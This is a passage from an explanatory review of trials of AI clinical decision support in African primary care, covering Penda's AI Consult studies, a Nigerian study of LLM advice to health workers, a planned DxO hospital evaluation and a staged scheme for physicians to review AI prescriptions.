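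*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts. Independent physicians read the notes of 5,666 visits and marked the errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

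#### The same model, used differently

In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and told them how often they ended a visit with a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 13% reduction was measured in the weeks after these changes. An earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60% of visits.

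GPT-4o tested alone would have scored the same throughout. This weakens the idea that a model's accuracy predicts its value to a clinic, and suggests that the disappointing trials on written cases might have gone better with more training for the clinicians. The improvement required longer visits as well as coaching. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

#### Judging care from notes

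The reviewing physicians often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong (kappa 0.23). This weakens the findings less than it might seem, because random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one.

A bigger problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. Suppose two officers ask the man with the fevers about his travels, but only one writes down the answer. A reviewer would think the other had never asked. Some of the errors that AI Consult prevented may therefore have been in record-keeping.

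OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by clinicians without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

### Graders who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tests grading from notes at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker interviewed each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic then saw the same patient, without knowing what the health worker had found, and provided the actual treatment. The physician then graded both versions of the plan without being told which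 was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little improvement. They judged that 43% of the original plans missed a diagnosis, and the model's comments didn't change that figure. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

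Academic physicians reviewed 59 of the patients using only the notes. They found that the model's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the physicians on site found a drop of only four points, which could have been due to chance.

Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure account for most of this disagreement. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training and may have recognised long-term risks that the clinic's physicians underrated. Or the clinic's physicians, having talked to the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study can't settle which explanation is right, so it doesn't prove that good writing misled the academics. But graders in NOHARM and ClinConsensus also judge written advice about patients they never met, and improvements on such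 benchmarks may look smaller with real patients.

#### Laboratory results

The researchers offered extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check who had each condition without relying on anyone's opinion of a note.

| Condition | Unneeded tests before the model's comments | After | People with the condition whom the health worker didn't test, before | After |
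|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

All figures are shares of patients. The model's comments reduced unneeded testing for malaria and increased unneeded testing for the other two conditions. They did not significantly change how many real cases the health workers would have tested for. A benchmark such as KlinikeBench, which gives credit for required tests and deducts nothing for extra ones, could have scored some of these changes as improvements.

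#### Choosing among suggestions

The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were barely better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Bean and colleagues saw something similar when members of the public chose among a chatbot's suggestions. Human review of an agent's advice is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad.

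The researchers also gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded instead of those the health worker had recorded. Its advice improved, which supports the finding from interactive benchmarks that missing information reduces accuracy. But the better history closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so poor questioning doesn't fully explain it.

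### A trial that followed the patients

The strongest evidence comes from a second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts then judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

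The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted result favours the tool. The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. If a clinic with such an uneven split had sicker patients, it could distort the raw comparison. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. That amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and plausibly anything from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

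#### Better notes, similar patients

Reviewers of 2,000 visits again preferred the records of officers with the tool, who had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. The University of Birmingham based its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on this kind of result. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in children. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest effect.

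Bad advice doesn't seem to be the reason, because an expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Nobody pushed them to use it, unlike in the earlier study.

Only 2% of the control group had a treatment failure, so even a perfect diagnostician could have helped at most 20 patients in 1,000. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

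Fourteen days is also too short to measure some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from his cold within two weeks and been counted as a success, even though his heart defect had been missed. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

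The trial supports the benchmark finding that a model can spot faults in a written plan, but it weakens the assumption that fewer faults in those plans will soon lead to healthier patients. It can't show whether an agent diagnoses better than a physician, because the officers weren't physicians and the model only advised them. GPT-4o is also an old model, though a newer one would be tested against the same low rate of treatment failure.

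The one practical benefit was lower spending on antibiotics, which fell by about 15 cents per patient. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, so the savings could cover its computing, though not the staff who maintain it.

### The planned hospital study of DxO

Microsoft intends to test DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

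The study could answer several questions that SDBench leaves open. Unlike SDBench's gatekeeper, these patients will forget some details and describe others badly. Some may have nothing seriously wrong, so the researchers could count false alarms for the first time. If the physicians do work independently, DxO's suggestions can't influence their diagnoses the way AMIE's may have.

Much depends on details that Microsoft hasn't announced. The researchers will need enough patients and a reference diagnosis that comes from neither DxO nor the physicians, preferably from tests and later visits. Suppose DxO is right and the physician wrong in 20% of cases, and the reverse is true in 10%. The study would then need about 230 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap, compared with the 98 in the AMIE study.

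A positive result would support the claim from SDBench that DxO reasons well about a case. A gap near zero would suggest that much of DxO's lead on SDBench came from the benchmark's rare diseases and unusual working conditions. Neither result would show that patients do better, because testing that requires doctors to act on the system's advice and researchers to track what happens to the patients.

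### Loosening the checks in stages

Physicians could also check an AI's decisions while it treats patients, and check fewer of them as its record grows. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe creams for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the prescriptions after the AI issues them, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

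Such a scheme would not change the diagnostic benchmarks, but the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate at each stage. If physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500, provided the later reviews were as careful as the first. That is probably good enough for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm before someone notices a problem. For chest pain, an error rate of 0.6% would mean six missed emergencies in every 1,000 patients, so physicians would have to check every decision for much longer.
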